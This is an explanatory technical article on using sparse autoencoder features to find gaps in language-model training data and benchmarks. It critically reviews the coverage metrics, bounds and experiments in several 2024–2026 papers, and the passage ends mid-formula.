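# Using sparse internal features to find and fix gaps in a language model's training data

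## Sparse features and what it means for data to cover them

Developers usually build a large language model in two stages. Pretraining teaches the model to predict text from a very large corpus. Post-training shapes how the model behaves, using smaller, more deliberately chosen datasets. One common method, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model to reproduce example responses. Another, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other. The results of both depend on what the examples contain, and a developer with fifty thousand examples cannot identify what is missing by reading them.

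Variety in a dataset's text is a poor guide to what the dataset covers. A safety dataset might hold thousands of harmful requests, long and short, polite and rude, each with a refusal, but no request for help with cheating in an exam. A model trained on it would get no practice at refusing such a request. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a report from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes this as a general weakness of safety data built from hand-made categories. Rare kinds of unsafe request fall outside the categories, and training mostly improves refusals for the kinds inside them.

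The usual measures of variety do not reliably catch such gaps. Li, Wu and colleagues compared several of them in *Less is Enough* (2026), using synthetic training sets for a toxicity detector, which flags harmful requests. Sets with a larger share of distinct words tended to produce worse detectors (a correlation of about −0.58), as did sets with more varied grammatical patterns (about −0.66). Measures of how widely the texts spread in meaning correlated weakly and inconsistently with performance. The entropy of word pairs, which is high when a dataset uses many word pairs evenly, did better, with a correlation of about +0.57.

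Li and colleagues and the Qwen Team look for variety inside the model instead. They use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that splits a model's internal activity into many separate features, most of which are inactive on any given text.

### From activations to features

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers called activations. Qwen3-8B, one of the models in the Qwen report, has 36 layers and uses 4,096 activations per token at each layer. People can rarely interpret a single activation, because the model spreads one concept over many activations and uses each activation for many concepts.

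An SAE rewrites such a vector as a short list of ingredients from a large dictionary. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, set out the standard form. Let x be an activation vector, and let the dictionary have many more entries than x has numbers. An encoder computes

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

where E is a matrix of weights, b and c are offsets, and ReLU turns every negative number into zero. The result z has one number for each dictionary entry. A decoder then rebuilds the original vector:

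x̂ = Dz + b

Each column of the matrix D is a direction in the space of activations, so the reconstruction is a weighted sum of directions, with the weights in z. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the sizes of the entries in z, so every active entry costs something, and λ sets the price. Without that price, the SAE could rebuild x by switching on thousands of entries at once, and no single entry would need to correspond to anything recognisable. With it, the cheapest solution uses few entries at a time, and many of them end up matching a pattern that recurs in text. Such an entry is a feature. (Some papers call it a latent.)

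The penalty also pushes all activations towards zero, including those that the reconstruction needs. Gao and colleagues replaced it with a fixed budget. Their TopK encoder keeps the k largest entries of z at each token and sets the rest to zero, so the loss is just the reconstruction error. Researchers can then choose the number of active features directly instead of tuning λ to reach it. The coverage studies use this variant. Li and colleagues trained a dictionary of 65,536 features with k set to 20, on activations from the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The Qwen Team trained a separate SAE for every layer of seven models, with dictionaries of roughly 32,000 to 128,000 features and a k of 50 or 100. A coverage figure therefore depends on the model and the SAE, and two figures are comparable only if the same SAE produced them.

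Some dictionary entries stop activating during training and never recover. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of entries die without countermeasures, and 7% die with them in their largest SAE, which has 16 million entries. The Qwen Team report a negligible number in almost all of their SAEs. Dead entries matter for measuring coverage because they would look like gaps in every dataset. A concept may also have no entry at all. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, warns that an SAE cannot recover a concept as reliably if the concept was absent or extremely rare in the SAE's own training data, which is a problem for a method meant to find rare behaviours.

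### From tokens to a yes or no for each example

The SAE produces one vector z per token, whereas a training set consists of whole examples. Max pooling turns the many vectors into one. For each feature i, it takes the largest activation at any token t in the example:

gᵢ = maxₜ zᵢ(t)

A feature fires on an example if its pooled value gᵢ is greater than a threshold δ. For example, a feature with activations of 0, 0, 2.4, 0.3 and 0 over five tokens has a pooled value of 2.4, so it fires at a threshold of 0 or 1 but not at 4. Li and colleagues leave out the opening tokens of the chat template, the fixed text that marks who is speaking, so that the pooled value reflects the user's words.

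Both groups set the threshold to zero by default. With a TopK encoder, a feature only has to rank among the k largest at one token in the text to pass this threshold. Li and colleagues trained their SAE on queries averaging 178 tokens. At 20 active features per token, one such query could activate up to 3,560 features, though the actual number is smaller because the same features recur across tokens. A long example has more chances to activate any given feature than a short one. Pooling also discards where a feature activated and at how many tokens.

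A developer can use one model's features to label text that another model wrote. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran text from many systems through one "reader model", Llama 3.3 70B, and used its feature firings as yes-or-no labels for tens of thousands of concepts. A developer can label a candidate training set in the same way before any training. Li and colleagues and the Qwen Team mostly label the data with the model they later fine-tune, reasoning that its own features best show which distinctions it already represents.

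### Labels and relevance

Training an SAE produces features that have numbers but no descriptions. To describe a feature, researchers collect the texts on which it activates most strongly and ask a language model what they have in common. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the ten strongest text spans for each feature, each at most 32 tokens long. The model could answer "Cannot Tell" if it found no pattern, and a separate query checked whether the summary matched the spans. The spans for feature 2039 are questions about which bank or which people would be easiest to rob, and the summary is about robbery and burglary. The spans for feature 17612 are about phones in exams and cheating without getting caught. Feature 46477 activates only on the word "According".

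Other groups vary this labelling method. Jiang and colleagues showed the labelling model ten random phrases that activate the feature and ten that do not, which let it compare the two sets. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026), a study of training data attribution (estimating which training examples caused a given behaviour), gave GPT-5 the 15 responses that most strongly activated each of only 32 features.

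Labels based on a feature's strongest activations can be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "activates on the word stop" scores well on an earlier automated test because it covers every case where the feature activates. But it also predicts activations on many sentences where the feature does not activate.

Labels let researchers judge which features matter for a task. Most features in a dictionary do not. For example, a feature that marks the word "According" is irrelevant to detecting toxicity. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini grade each feature's relevance as "Yes", "Probably", "Maybe" or "No", following written guidelines for the task, and dropped the features it graded "No". The Qwen Team had a judge model give each feature a score between 0 and 1 and kept those above a cut-off.

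Li and colleagues also had two graduate-level annotators check a sample of the features that GPT-4o-mini had accepted as relevant, using the same text spans. Both annotators confirmed 84% to 86% of the features, depending on the task, and both rejected 4% to 6%. The rest were unclear or disputed. This suggests that most features on the list belong there, but the annotators saw no rejected features, so the audit doesn't measure how many relevant ones GPT-4o-mini wrongly rejected. Those errors matter because a feature that is left off the list can never be identified as a gap.

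### Coverage and missing features

Feature coverage is the share of features in a chosen set that fire on at least one example in a dataset. The two published definitions differ in how the set is chosen.

Li and colleagues use an anchor set, a reference dataset that shows which features the target task involves. Write F(P) for the relevant features that fire at least once in the anchor set, and F(Q) for the relevant features that fire at least once in the training data. Their measure, Feature Activation Coverage (FAC), is the ratio of the two counts:

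FAC = |F(Q)| / |F(P)|

The missing features are those in F(P) but not in F(Q). For toxicity detection, the anchor set was 8,637 examples from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations with an AI assistant that includes deliberate attempts to provoke harmful answers. Li and colleagues compared this set with their starting data and found 214 missing features. Using the same procedure, they found 2,004 for general instruction following and only 5 for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

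Suppose a developer wants a model to recognise harmful requests. The anchor set activates ten relevant features, and the training set activates six of them.

| Relevant feature | Training examples that fire it |
|---|---|
| Theft and burglary | 1,000 |
| Weapons | 640 |
| Illegal drugs | 410 |
| Insults | 220 |
| Breaking into accounts | 35 |
| Forged documents | 1 |
| Cheating in exams | 0 |
| Stalking | 0 |
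| Insurance fraud | 0 |
| Self-harm | 0 |

The data covers six of the ten features, so coverage is 60%, and the last four features are missing. Forged documents, with one example, count as much as theft, with a thousand. If the developer deletes 999 theft examples, coverage stays at 60%, as long as the other five features still fire on at least one remaining example. If the developer adds one request about cheating on an exam, coverage rises to 70%.

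The formula can overstate coverage because F(Q) includes every relevant feature that fires on the training data, even if it never fires on the anchor set. If the training set in the example also activated two relevant features absent from the anchor set, the ratio would be eight out of ten, although the same four features would still be missing. The 60% above avoids this by counting only features that fire on the anchor set. It helps to list the missing features alongside FAC.

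*Qwen-Scope* measures coverage against a target list instead of an anchor set. The list contains every feature whose relevance score passes the cut-off, whether or not it fires on any reference text. Coverage is the share of listed features that fire on at least one example in the dataset, and a missing feature is a listed one that never fires in the existing training data. Suppose the judge's list contains the ten features in the table and two more, say kidnapping and bribery, that fire in neither the anchor set nor the training set. The same training data then covers six of the twelve features, or 50%, and the other six are missing.

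The choice between an anchor set and a target list changes both the score and the list of gaps. An anchor set bases the count on real text from the task, but it cannot reveal features missing from both the set and the training data. A target list can reveal those features, but it depends more on the judge, because a feature the judge accepts by mistake counts as a gap until someone produces an example that activates it.

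The Qwen Team call their measure "intentionally coarse" because it does not account for how often or how strongly a feature fires, and they present it as a first pass. When there is room for more synthetic data, they suggest adding features that fire on very few examples in the existing data. That would put forged documents back among the targets. To test whether the coarseness hurts results, Li and colleagues trained toxicity detectors with two other versions of FAC, one that weights each feature by how often it fires and one that weights it by how strongly. On a scale of 0 to 100, where detectors score higher for catching toxic requests without false alarms, the results were 61.7 with frequency weights, 63.0 with strength weights and 62.6 with the original FAC, which records only whether a feature fires. The differences are small, but each synthetic set had only about 200 examples, so the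 comparison does not show whether one example of a feature helps a model as much as a thousand.

### The four proposed uses

*Qwen-Scope* ends with directions for future research. One of them, which the Qwen Team call data-centric interpretability, would use features to identify behaviours that the training data under-covers, decide which examples to prioritise, guide the writing of synthetic data, and trace undesirable behaviour to the data that caused it.

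Using the definitions above, a developer can find under-covered behaviours by computing the missing features and reading their labels. When choosing which examples to add, the developer can favour those that activate features not yet activated by the chosen data. To generate new examples, the developer can prompt a language model with the label of a missing feature, then use the SAE to check whether the new text activates that feature.

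Attribution traces a trained model's behaviour back to the training examples that caused it. A feature firing on an example does not show that the example caused the behaviour, so attribution needs more than feature activations. The established tool is the influence function, which uses gradients to estimate how the model's output would change if a training example had been given more or less weight. Both papers that *Qwen-Scope* cites for this research direction are about influence functions.

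An earlier chapter of *Qwen-Scope* already tries synthesis. The Qwen Team computed the missing safety features for Qwen3-8B, generated prompts and responses to activate them, and fine-tuned the model on these examples. *Qwen-Scope* cautions that coverage "by itself [...] does not guarantee improved downstream behavior", so the team treated the link between the two as a hypothesis and ran the training experiment to test it.

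## The theoretical argument that missing features cost performance

The Qwen Team relied on an experiment to test whether better coverage leads to better behaviour. Li and colleagues also give a mathematical argument. They derive an upper limit on how far a model's results on its task can differ from its results in training, and argue that filling in missing features lowers this limit.

### The distribution gap and the sampling error

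Training minimises a loss, a number that is higher the worse the model does on an example. Let P be the distribution of task data, meaning the requests the model will face, and let Q be the distribution from which the synthetic training examples come. Write R(P) and R(Q) for the model's average loss over each distribution, and R̂ for its average loss on the finite set of examples it trained on. Li and colleagues define the generalisation error as |R(P) − R̂| and show that

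|R(P) − R̂| ≤ 2C · TV(P, Q) + |R(Q) − R̂|

where C is the largest possible loss on one example. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If 1% of task requests are about cheating in exams and no training example is, the distance is at least 0.01.

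The TV term is the distribution gap, the part of the error that comes from training on a different mix of data than the task's. The last term is the sampling error, which arises because a finite training set represents Q imperfectly.

This form of bound is older than the work on features. *Toward Understanding Generative Data Augmentation* (Zheng, Wu and Li, 2023) splits the error in the same way for mixtures of real and generated data, and *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Synthetic Data in LLM Post-Training* (Gan and Liu, 2024) applies the bound to language models. Gan and Liu have C where Li and colleagues have 2C. The smaller constant is correct because, when every loss lies between 0 and C, the average losses under P and Q differ by at most C times the total variation distance.

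A model can have a low generalisation error, as defined here, and still perform poorly. Suppose one model has a training loss of 0.30 and a task loss of 0.32, and another has a training loss of 0.02 and a task loss of 0.20. Their errors are 0.02 and 0.18, so the model with the larger error is better at the task. The inequality does limit task loss to at most the training loss plus the bound, but removing a feature from the training data can raise this upper limit without raising the loss itself. For example, a model trained without requests for help with cheating may still refuse them because it learned to refuse other requests. Proving that missing features reduce performance would require a lower limit on the damage. The strong correlation that Li and colleagues report between coverage and performance is separate, empirical evidence.

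*Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* (Kua and Song, 2026) bounds a more useful quantity for image classifiers, the excess risk, which is how far a classifier's expected loss on real data exceeds the lowest loss that any classifier of the same type could reach. In the paper's experiments, generators whose images were further from the real ones tended to help less on five of six datasets, which fits the idea of a distribution gap. Kua and Song warn that such bounds are often vacuous for deep networks, meaning so loose that they allow any outcome, and that theirs does not guarantee a gain in accuracy.

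The inequality also requires C to be finite, but the usual training loss for a language model, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct token, has no maximum. When discussing the sampling error, Li and colleagues acknowledge that language-model losses often break such assumptions, but their distribution gap still relies on this one. The inequality therefore suits measures such as a detector's error rate, where C is 1, better than the loss that training minimises.

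### From text to features

Nobody can compute the total variation distance between two distributions of text directly. Li and colleagues therefore replace it with a quantity that involves features. Let Z be the list of pooled feature activations for a text. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives

TV(P, Q) ≤ √(½ KL(P ‖ Q)) = √(½ [KL(P_Z ‖ Q_Z) + ε])

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages, over the task data, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two distributions assign. KL(P_Z ‖ Q_Z) compares how often each combination of feature activations occurs in the two distributions, and ε covers the remaining differences between texts with the same activations.

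Li and colleagues call ε "non-optimizable" because matching the features does not reduce it. For example, a one-line request and a long role-play might activate the same features, so a training set with only one-line requests could match the task's features and still lack the role-play. To limit this, Li and colleagues prompt the generator with real text spans that strongly activate the target feature. This may make the synthetic text more realistic, but the objective still does not include ε, which could be large.

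The step through KL also loses a lot of precision for rare features. Suppose a feature fires on 1% of task data and 0.01% of training data, or one training example in 10,000. Looking only at whether this feature fires, the true distance is 0.01 − 0.0001 = 0.0099. The divergence is

0.01 ln(0.01/0.0001) + 0.99 ln(0.99/0.9999) ≈ 0.036

and Pinsker's inequality turns this into a bound of about 0.13, nearly fourteen times the true distance. For a detector's error rate, a distribution gap of 2 × 0.13 would allow a difference of about 27 percentage points. The actual mismatch in this feature could account for a difference of one point at most.

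The bound soon becomes useless as the number of missing features grows. The divergences of independent features add up, so 56 features like this one would push the Pinsker bound above 1, the largest value the distance can take. Li and colleagues found 214 missing features for toxicity detection alone.

### Why firing once is not a sufficient goal

If the feature never fires in the training data, the divergence contains the term 0.01 ln(0.01/0), which is infinite. The bound is then also infinite, and so uninformative, although the true distance is only 0.01. The table shows what happens as the feature appears in more of the 10,000 training examples while still firing on 1% of task data.

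| Training examples that fire the feature | Covered? | True distance | Pinsker bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 0.0100 | infinite |
| 1 | Yes | 0.0099 | 0.13 |
| 10 | Yes | 0.0090 | 0.08 |
| 50 | Yes | 0.0050 | 0.03 |
| 100 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 500 | Yes | 0.0400 | 0.11 |

The first example makes the bound finite and changes the coverage score, but it reduces the true distance by only 1%. Most of the remaining distance is removed between the tenth example and the hundredth, while coverage stays the same. Coverage is still unchanged at 500 examples, although the feature is then so over-represented that the distance is four times what it was with no examples.

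Li and colleagues justify coverage by replacing the divergence with a simpler one. They give every relevant feature that fires in the task data the same probability, do the same for the training data, and compare the two uniform distributions. The simplified divergence is infinite if the training data lacks any of the task's features and zero if the two sets of features are identical. They then prove that adding an example for each missing feature makes it finite. The proof is correct, but the simplified divergence ignores how often features occur. If requests about theft made up half the task data and one in 10,000 training examples, the simplified divergence could be zero while the true distance was about 0.5. Li and colleagues do not show that the original divergence is small whenever the simplified one is.

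The proof also requires only that each missing feature has a probability above zero of firing on an example from the new training mixture. If the new examples make up a share α of the mixture, that probability is at least α divided by the number of missing features. With 214 missing features and a share of 1%, each feature fires on at least one example in 21,400 on average.

Another part of the paper's appendix supports a more demanding goal than covering every feature. When Li and colleagues model features as independent yes-or-no events, the divergence is smallest if each feature fires as often in the training data as in the task data. The divergence is infinite until every feature is covered, but after that, matching the frequencies more closely still improves the bound.

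There may still be practical reasons to aim for coverage. An anchor set of a few thousand examples gives a poor estimate of how often a rare feature fires, and Li and colleagues suggest that this noise is why frequency weighting did slightly worse in their test. A developer may also want more examples of a rare, dangerous request than the task data contain. These arguments are reasonable, but they don't follow from the bound.

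### Low entropy and diversity

For the sampling error, Li and colleagues derive a second bound:

average sampling error ≤ √(2σ²I/n) + cI/n ≤ √(2σ²H/n) + cH/n

Here n is the number of training examples, and σ and c describe how widely the losses vary. I is the mutual information between the training set and the trained model's weights, which measures how much the weights reveal about the particular examples used. Xu and Raginsky derived bounds of this type in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms* (2017), and Li and colleagues build their proof on a theorem from Banerjee and Montúfar's *Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds* (2021). Intuitively, a model that has memorised its examples can score well on them without learning anything that carries over to new ones.

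H is the entropy of the training set, a measure of how unpredictable its contents are. The weights cannot hold more information about the training set than the set itself contains, so I is at most H. Li and colleagues conclude that a synthetic set with lower entropy reduces the sampling error.

Replacing I with H makes the bound much less useful. For n independent examples, H is n times the entropy of a single example, so n cancels and the bound no longer shrinks as the dataset grows. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, the bound exceeds 1 when the generator chooses among as few as eight equally likely texts.

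The proof also has a gap. It bounds the average of R(Q) − R̂, in which positive and negative differences cancel, but the sampling error is the absolute value of that difference. A model whose weights ignore the training data has I = 0, so the bound with I would make its sampling error zero. But its average loss on a finite sample would still differ from R(Q) by chance.

Low entropy is an odd goal for a method meant to produce diverse data, because entropy is lowest when the generator writes the same text every time. That eliminates the sampling error but leaves a very large distribution gap. Xu and Raginsky describe the general problem as balancing fitting the data against generalising from it. Li and colleagues try to do both by covering many features while narrowing the range of texts written for each one. They narrow the range by showing the generator one example that activates the feature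 strongly and one that activates it weakly.

This is a sensible way to keep the generator on target, but it need not lower total entropy. One feature with 100 equally likely texts has an entropy of ln 100, or about 4.6, per example. Two hundred features with five texts each make 1,000 equally likely texts and an entropy of about 6.9. The second dataset has fewer texts per feature but is much broader overall, so its bound on the sampling error is worse. In their appendix, Li and colleagues instead analyse the entropy of examples that activate all the missing features at once, though hardly any real request would do this. They show that this entropy, multiplied by a small factor, is a lower limit on the total, but reducing a lower limit does not by itself reduce the total.

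Gan and Liu instead emphasize that synthetic data help by adding information from the generating model that the original examples lack. A developer can't use either analysis to determine how varied a synthetic set should be.

### Features compared with clusters

A developer could also measure coverage without an SAE. A dense embedding represents a whole text as one vector, and a clustering algorithm can group similar vectors. A cluster counts as covered if it contains at least one generated text. Li and colleagues compare this method with feature coverage in Proposition G.1.

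The cluster method assigns each feature to the cluster that contains the largest share of the anchor texts that activate it, and counts the feature as covered if any generated text falls in that cluster. For example, if requests for homework help and for help with cheating share a cluster, a generated homework question makes the cheating feature look covered, even if no generated text activates it.

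Let L be the share of features that the cluster method wrongly counts as covered in this way, and E the share on which the two methods disagree in either direction. The proposition states that

E ≥ L ≥ 0

If the anchor set activates ten features and the cluster method wrongly counts two as covered and one as missing, L is 0.2 and E is 0.3.

The inequality holds because disagreements of one kind are a subset of all disagreements. It does not show that features are the better measure, because Li and colleagues assume from the start that SAE coverage is correct, calling it "exact by construction". Someone who assumed the clusters were correct could prove the same thing about the SAE. Training experiments are needed to determine whether features or clusters better identify useful training data, and Li and colleagues ran one.

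### Concepts the model already has

None of these inequalities has a term for what a model learned in pretraining, but the argument in *Qwen-Scope* starts from that prior learning. *Qwen-Scope* takes up a claim it credits to Lindsey and colleagues (2025), that a model already represents the concept of harmful content before post-training. On this account, post-training links that concept to refusing, rather than teaching refusal as an entirely new ability.

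The Qwen Team extend this to individual features. Their SAEs learn from the same kind of data as the base model, so a feature for cheating in exams suggests that the model already represents the idea. If the feature never fires in the safety data, the model may represent cheating without having learned to refuse to help with it. A few examples might then be enough to teach it to refuse, because it would not also have to learn the concept. This would give a reason for covering a feature with very little data, which the bounds do not provide.

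The hypothesis depends on whether post-training links each harmful concept to refusal separately or links one general concept of harm to refusal. If the links are separate, every missing feature is a potential failure. With one general link, a model that has learned to refuse requests about theft and weapons may also refuse requests about cheating, and the missing feature then has little effect on performance. As the Qwen Team report it, the claim about refusal concerns harmful content in general, so it fits the second possibility at least as well as the first.

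The Qwen Team do not claim to have settled this, and they call coverage only a "representation-level proxy".

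## Studies that describe datasets and benchmarks by their features

Researchers use the word "gap" for three different problems. A data gap means that a type of request, such as asking for help with cheating in exams, is rare in the training data. A test gap means that it is rare in benchmarks, the standard sets of questions developers use to score models. A performance gap means that the model responds to it badly. None of these implies another. A model may reliably refuse requests for help with cheating without having trained on any, and if no benchmark includes them, it may handle them badly without anyone noticing.

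Several groups have looked for these gaps by using sparse features to describe data, without training a model on it. This takes far less compute than a training experiment and can reveal patterns that nobody thought to look for.

### Comparing datasets and finding patterns in them

Jiang and colleagues label texts with the features of a single reader model. They use these labels to compare datasets, find features that occur together, and cluster and retrieve texts.

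The method compares two datasets by computing the share of texts in each on which a feature fires and subtracting one share from the other. If a feature for polite refusals fires on 12% of the texts in one dataset and 3% in another, the difference is 9 percentage points. When there are several datasets, the method subtracts the highest share among the others from the target's share, so a large positive difference marks a feature that is distinctive of the target dataset.

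They first tried this on datasets with known differences: film descriptions from different genres, and answers that one model wrote in different tones. GPT-5 judged how well the five features that differed most between datasets matched the known difference, giving 1 for the same idea, 0.5 for a related idea and 0 for an unrelated one. The average score was 0.75 for genres and 0.8 for tones.

For datasets without a known answer, they added two steps to compensate for poor feature labels. A language model relabelled the top 200 features and condensed them into at most ten hypotheses, and a judge model then checked every text for the property in each hypothesis. On 1,000 chat prompts, they found that xAI's Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than any of nine other leading models, by 20 percentage points.

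The alternative was to have a language model read pairs of responses, propose differences, and summarise or cluster its proposals. The differences it found were smaller on average, and it used two to eight times as many tokens. SAEs need fewer tokens largely because a dataset's feature activations can be reused in every later comparison, whereas the language model has to read the responses again each time. SAEs still take more compute to run than dense embeddings.

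To find features that occur together, Jiang and colleagues use normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(i, j) = ln[p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j))] / (−ln p(i, j))

Here p(i) is the share of texts on which feature i fires, and p(i, j) is the share on which both features fire. The NPMI is 0 for independent features and 1 for features that always fire together. If two features each fire on 2% of texts and fire together on 1%, they coincide 25 times as often as they would by chance, and their NPMI is about 0.70. Many pairs with a high NPMI are trivial, like "dog" and "pet", so Jiang and colleagues keep only pairs whose labels differ in meaning.

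To test whether sparse features can reveal correlations in a dataset, researchers hid ten unusual texts, such as Croatian passages full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The features recovered the planted correlations. A language model that read the whole collection found them only in some orderings of the texts.

The most useful result for training data concerns Tulu 3, an open model fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B. In a sample of 10,000 of its SFT examples, features for maths, lists and mathematical typesetting in the prompts coincided with a feature for "hope" in the responses. Jiang and colleagues read the examples and found that many maths answers contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". The phrase came from a formatting instruction that the Tulu developers gave to the model that wrote the data. The language-model baseline did not find this correlation.

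Jiang and colleagues then wrote new prompts to test Tulu 3 and found that it had learned the phrase. It tended to use the phrase for problems with several parts and a character in the story, including some coding problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a different fine-tuned version of the same base model, never used it. The training data are therefore the likely source, although nobody retrained Tulu 3 without the phrase to confirm this. A list of missing features would not reveal this unwanted habit, because it came from something the data contained too often.

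Features can also sort texts by properties other than topic. Jiang and colleagues clustered 1,000 solutions to GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems, using only the 500 features whose labels were closest to "step by step reasoning". The clusters reflected how the solutions were written. Some went through the steps with "First" and "Then", while others linked them with "so" and "since". Dense embeddings grouped the same solutions by subject, such as money or travel times. The feature-based clusters were less distinct. When a language model reassigned each solution using only the cluster descriptions, it agreed with the original cluster in 55% to 75% of cases, compared with over 90% for two of the three clusters from dense embeddings.

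The same difference appears in retrieval. In a search for a model "stuck in a repetitive loop", dense embeddings returned a text about loops, while the features returned a text that repeated itself. A developer could use such a search to find the few training examples that show a rare behaviour. Across six collections of 10,000 texts, retrieval by features generally matched or beat the alternatives, and did best on text resembling the SAE's training data.

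The SAE's dictionary limits all four tasks. Jiang and colleagues used one with 65,536 features but found labels for only 61,521. They suggest this is because Goodfire, the company that trained it, removed many features related to harmful content. Anyone auditing a safety dataset with such a dictionary could miss the gaps they were looking for. Comparing two datasets also has the same limitation as using an anchor set, since a behaviour absent from both datasets produces a difference of zero.

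### What the labels in preference data reward

Preference datasets, which are used for DPO, contain pairs of responses with a label for the one that someone preferred. A dataset with thousands of refusals provides no information about whether people prefer refusals if both responses in each pair refuse. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes measurable preferences, the ways in which paired responses differ, from expressed preferences, the differences that predict the label.

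Movva and colleagues train a separate SAE for each dataset, using dense embeddings instead of a language model's activations. For each pair of responses, they subtract one embedding from the other, and the SAE breaks the difference down into features. Each SAE has only 32 features, of which about four are active per pair. GPT-5 describes each feature after seeing five pairs, and Movva and colleagues keep a description only if a second model can use it to predict the feature's values on new pairs.

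They then fit a logistic regression for each feature:

Pr(A preferred) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

The feature's value z shows which response has more of the property, ℓ is the difference in length, and σ converts the sum into a probability. People often prefer longer answers, so without ℓ any feature common in long answers would look popular. A positive β means that, at equal length, the response with more of the feature is more likely to be preferred. Movva and colleagues convert β into a change in win rate, the percentage of comparisons that a response wins.

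They applied this to seven datasets, and the table gives some results for five. LMArena collects votes from users who compare chatbots. HH-RLHF is the collection Li and colleagues used as their anchor set. PRISM and Community Alignment contain conversations about values, and the Reddit data come from users' posts.

| Dataset | Property of the response | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
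| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

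The datasets reward conflicting behaviour. Labels in HH-RLHF favour refusing harmful requests, while LMArena's users vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Jokes make a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena but less likely in HH-RLHF. A developer who mixes these datasets may be training a model on contradictory signals, even though every relevant feature is present in the data.

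Movva and colleagues read the examples behind the sustainability result and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. Without the text, the label misleadingly suggests hostility to environmental concerns, though 75% of the annotators describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A model could still learn to avoid the subject when it is relevant.

The features capture much of the information in the labels. They predicted preferences with a score of 0.672, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A reward model, which is a language model trained to predict which response people prefer, scored 0.766. The features also matched 60% of the reasons annotators wrote in Community Alignment, while randomly chosen inactive features matched 33%. These are correlations, and Movva and colleagues note that the features may not be what caused people to choose a response.

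The researchers also changed labels in the LMArena data. They found pairs in which one response refused and the other was unsafe, and swapped the labels on up to 1,000 of those with the strongest feature values. A reward model trained on the original labels picked the safe answer in 8.9% of the safety questions on the RewardBench 2 benchmark, where guessing would score 25%. Swapping 1,000 labels raised this to 46.2%, with no clear loss in other skills. The refusal feature occurred in 16% of LMArena's pairs, so the low safety score came from how users had labelled refusals, and more pairs with the same kind of votes would probably not have helped.

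### Redundant and overlapping benchmarks

Benchmarks may test some things many times and miss others. In *Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen Team try to measure this from features alone, to avoid running many models on each benchmark.

A benchmark's footprint, F(D), is the set of features active at the last token of at least one of its N questions. Using the last token makes this narrower than max pooling, since a feature active only in the middle of a question does not count. Features of any type count, with no filter for relevance.

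The Qwen Team's reference measure uses the scores of 26 checkpoints, which are versions of models saved at different points in pretraining and trained on different mixtures of data. The team ranks the checkpoints by their scores on the full benchmark, ranks them again by their scores on random subsets of n questions, and measures how well the two rankings agree. The performance-based redundancy is this agreement averaged over all values of n. A high value means that small subsets give nearly the same ranking as the full benchmark.

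The version based on features replaces agreement with coverage. Let cₙ be the share of the footprint that n randomly chosen questions activate on average. Feature redundancy is

R̂(D) = (1/N)(c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) × N/|F(D)| = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N)/|F(D)|

The average of cₙ is high if a few questions activate most of the footprint, and the factor N/|F(D)| is high if the benchmark has many questions for each feature. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and 1,000 features, and its coverage grows steadily until the last question. The values of cₙ add up to about 500, so its redundancy is about 0.5. With 2,000 features and the same steady growth, the redundancy would be about 0.25. If 100 questions were enough to activate all 1,000 features, it would be about 0.95.

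Across 17 benchmarks, the rank correlation between feature redundancy and performance-based redundancy was about 0.85. Part of this correlation may come from the number of questions. Adding more questions of the same kind raises both measures, because the extra questions add no new features and a subset of a given size becomes a smaller fraction of the benchmark. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the Qwen Team report that GSM8K, with 1,319 questions, is more redundant than MMLU-Redux, with 3,000, and that SuperGPQA has relatively low redundancy despite its 26,529 questions. But they do not report how well the number of questions alone predicts performance-based redundancy, so it is unclear how much the features add.

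The Qwen Team also compare footprints. They divide the number of features two benchmarks share by the number in the first:

overlap(D₁, D₂) = |F(D₁) ∩ F(D₂)| / |F(D₁)|

MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, contains 63% of GSM8K's features, while GSM8K contains only 10% of MATH's, so MATH has about six times as many features. The Qwen Team suggest that a developer who already uses MATH can drop GSM8K with little loss. They infer this from the overlap, but the 37% of GSM8K's features that are missing from MATH might include some that matter.

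To test whether overlap means anything for scores, they compared eight benchmarks in 28 pairs. Pairs with more shared features (relative to the smaller footprint) also tended to give the checkpoints similar scores, with a correlation of 68.4%. But a checkpoint with more training usually improves on everything, so scores on two unrelated benchmarks can rise together. The Qwen Team corrected for this with a partial correlation, using the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU as a stand-in for general ability:

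ρ(i, j | M) = [ρ(i, j) − ρ(i, M)ρ(j, M)] / √[(1 − ρ(i, M)²)(1 − ρ(j, M)²)]

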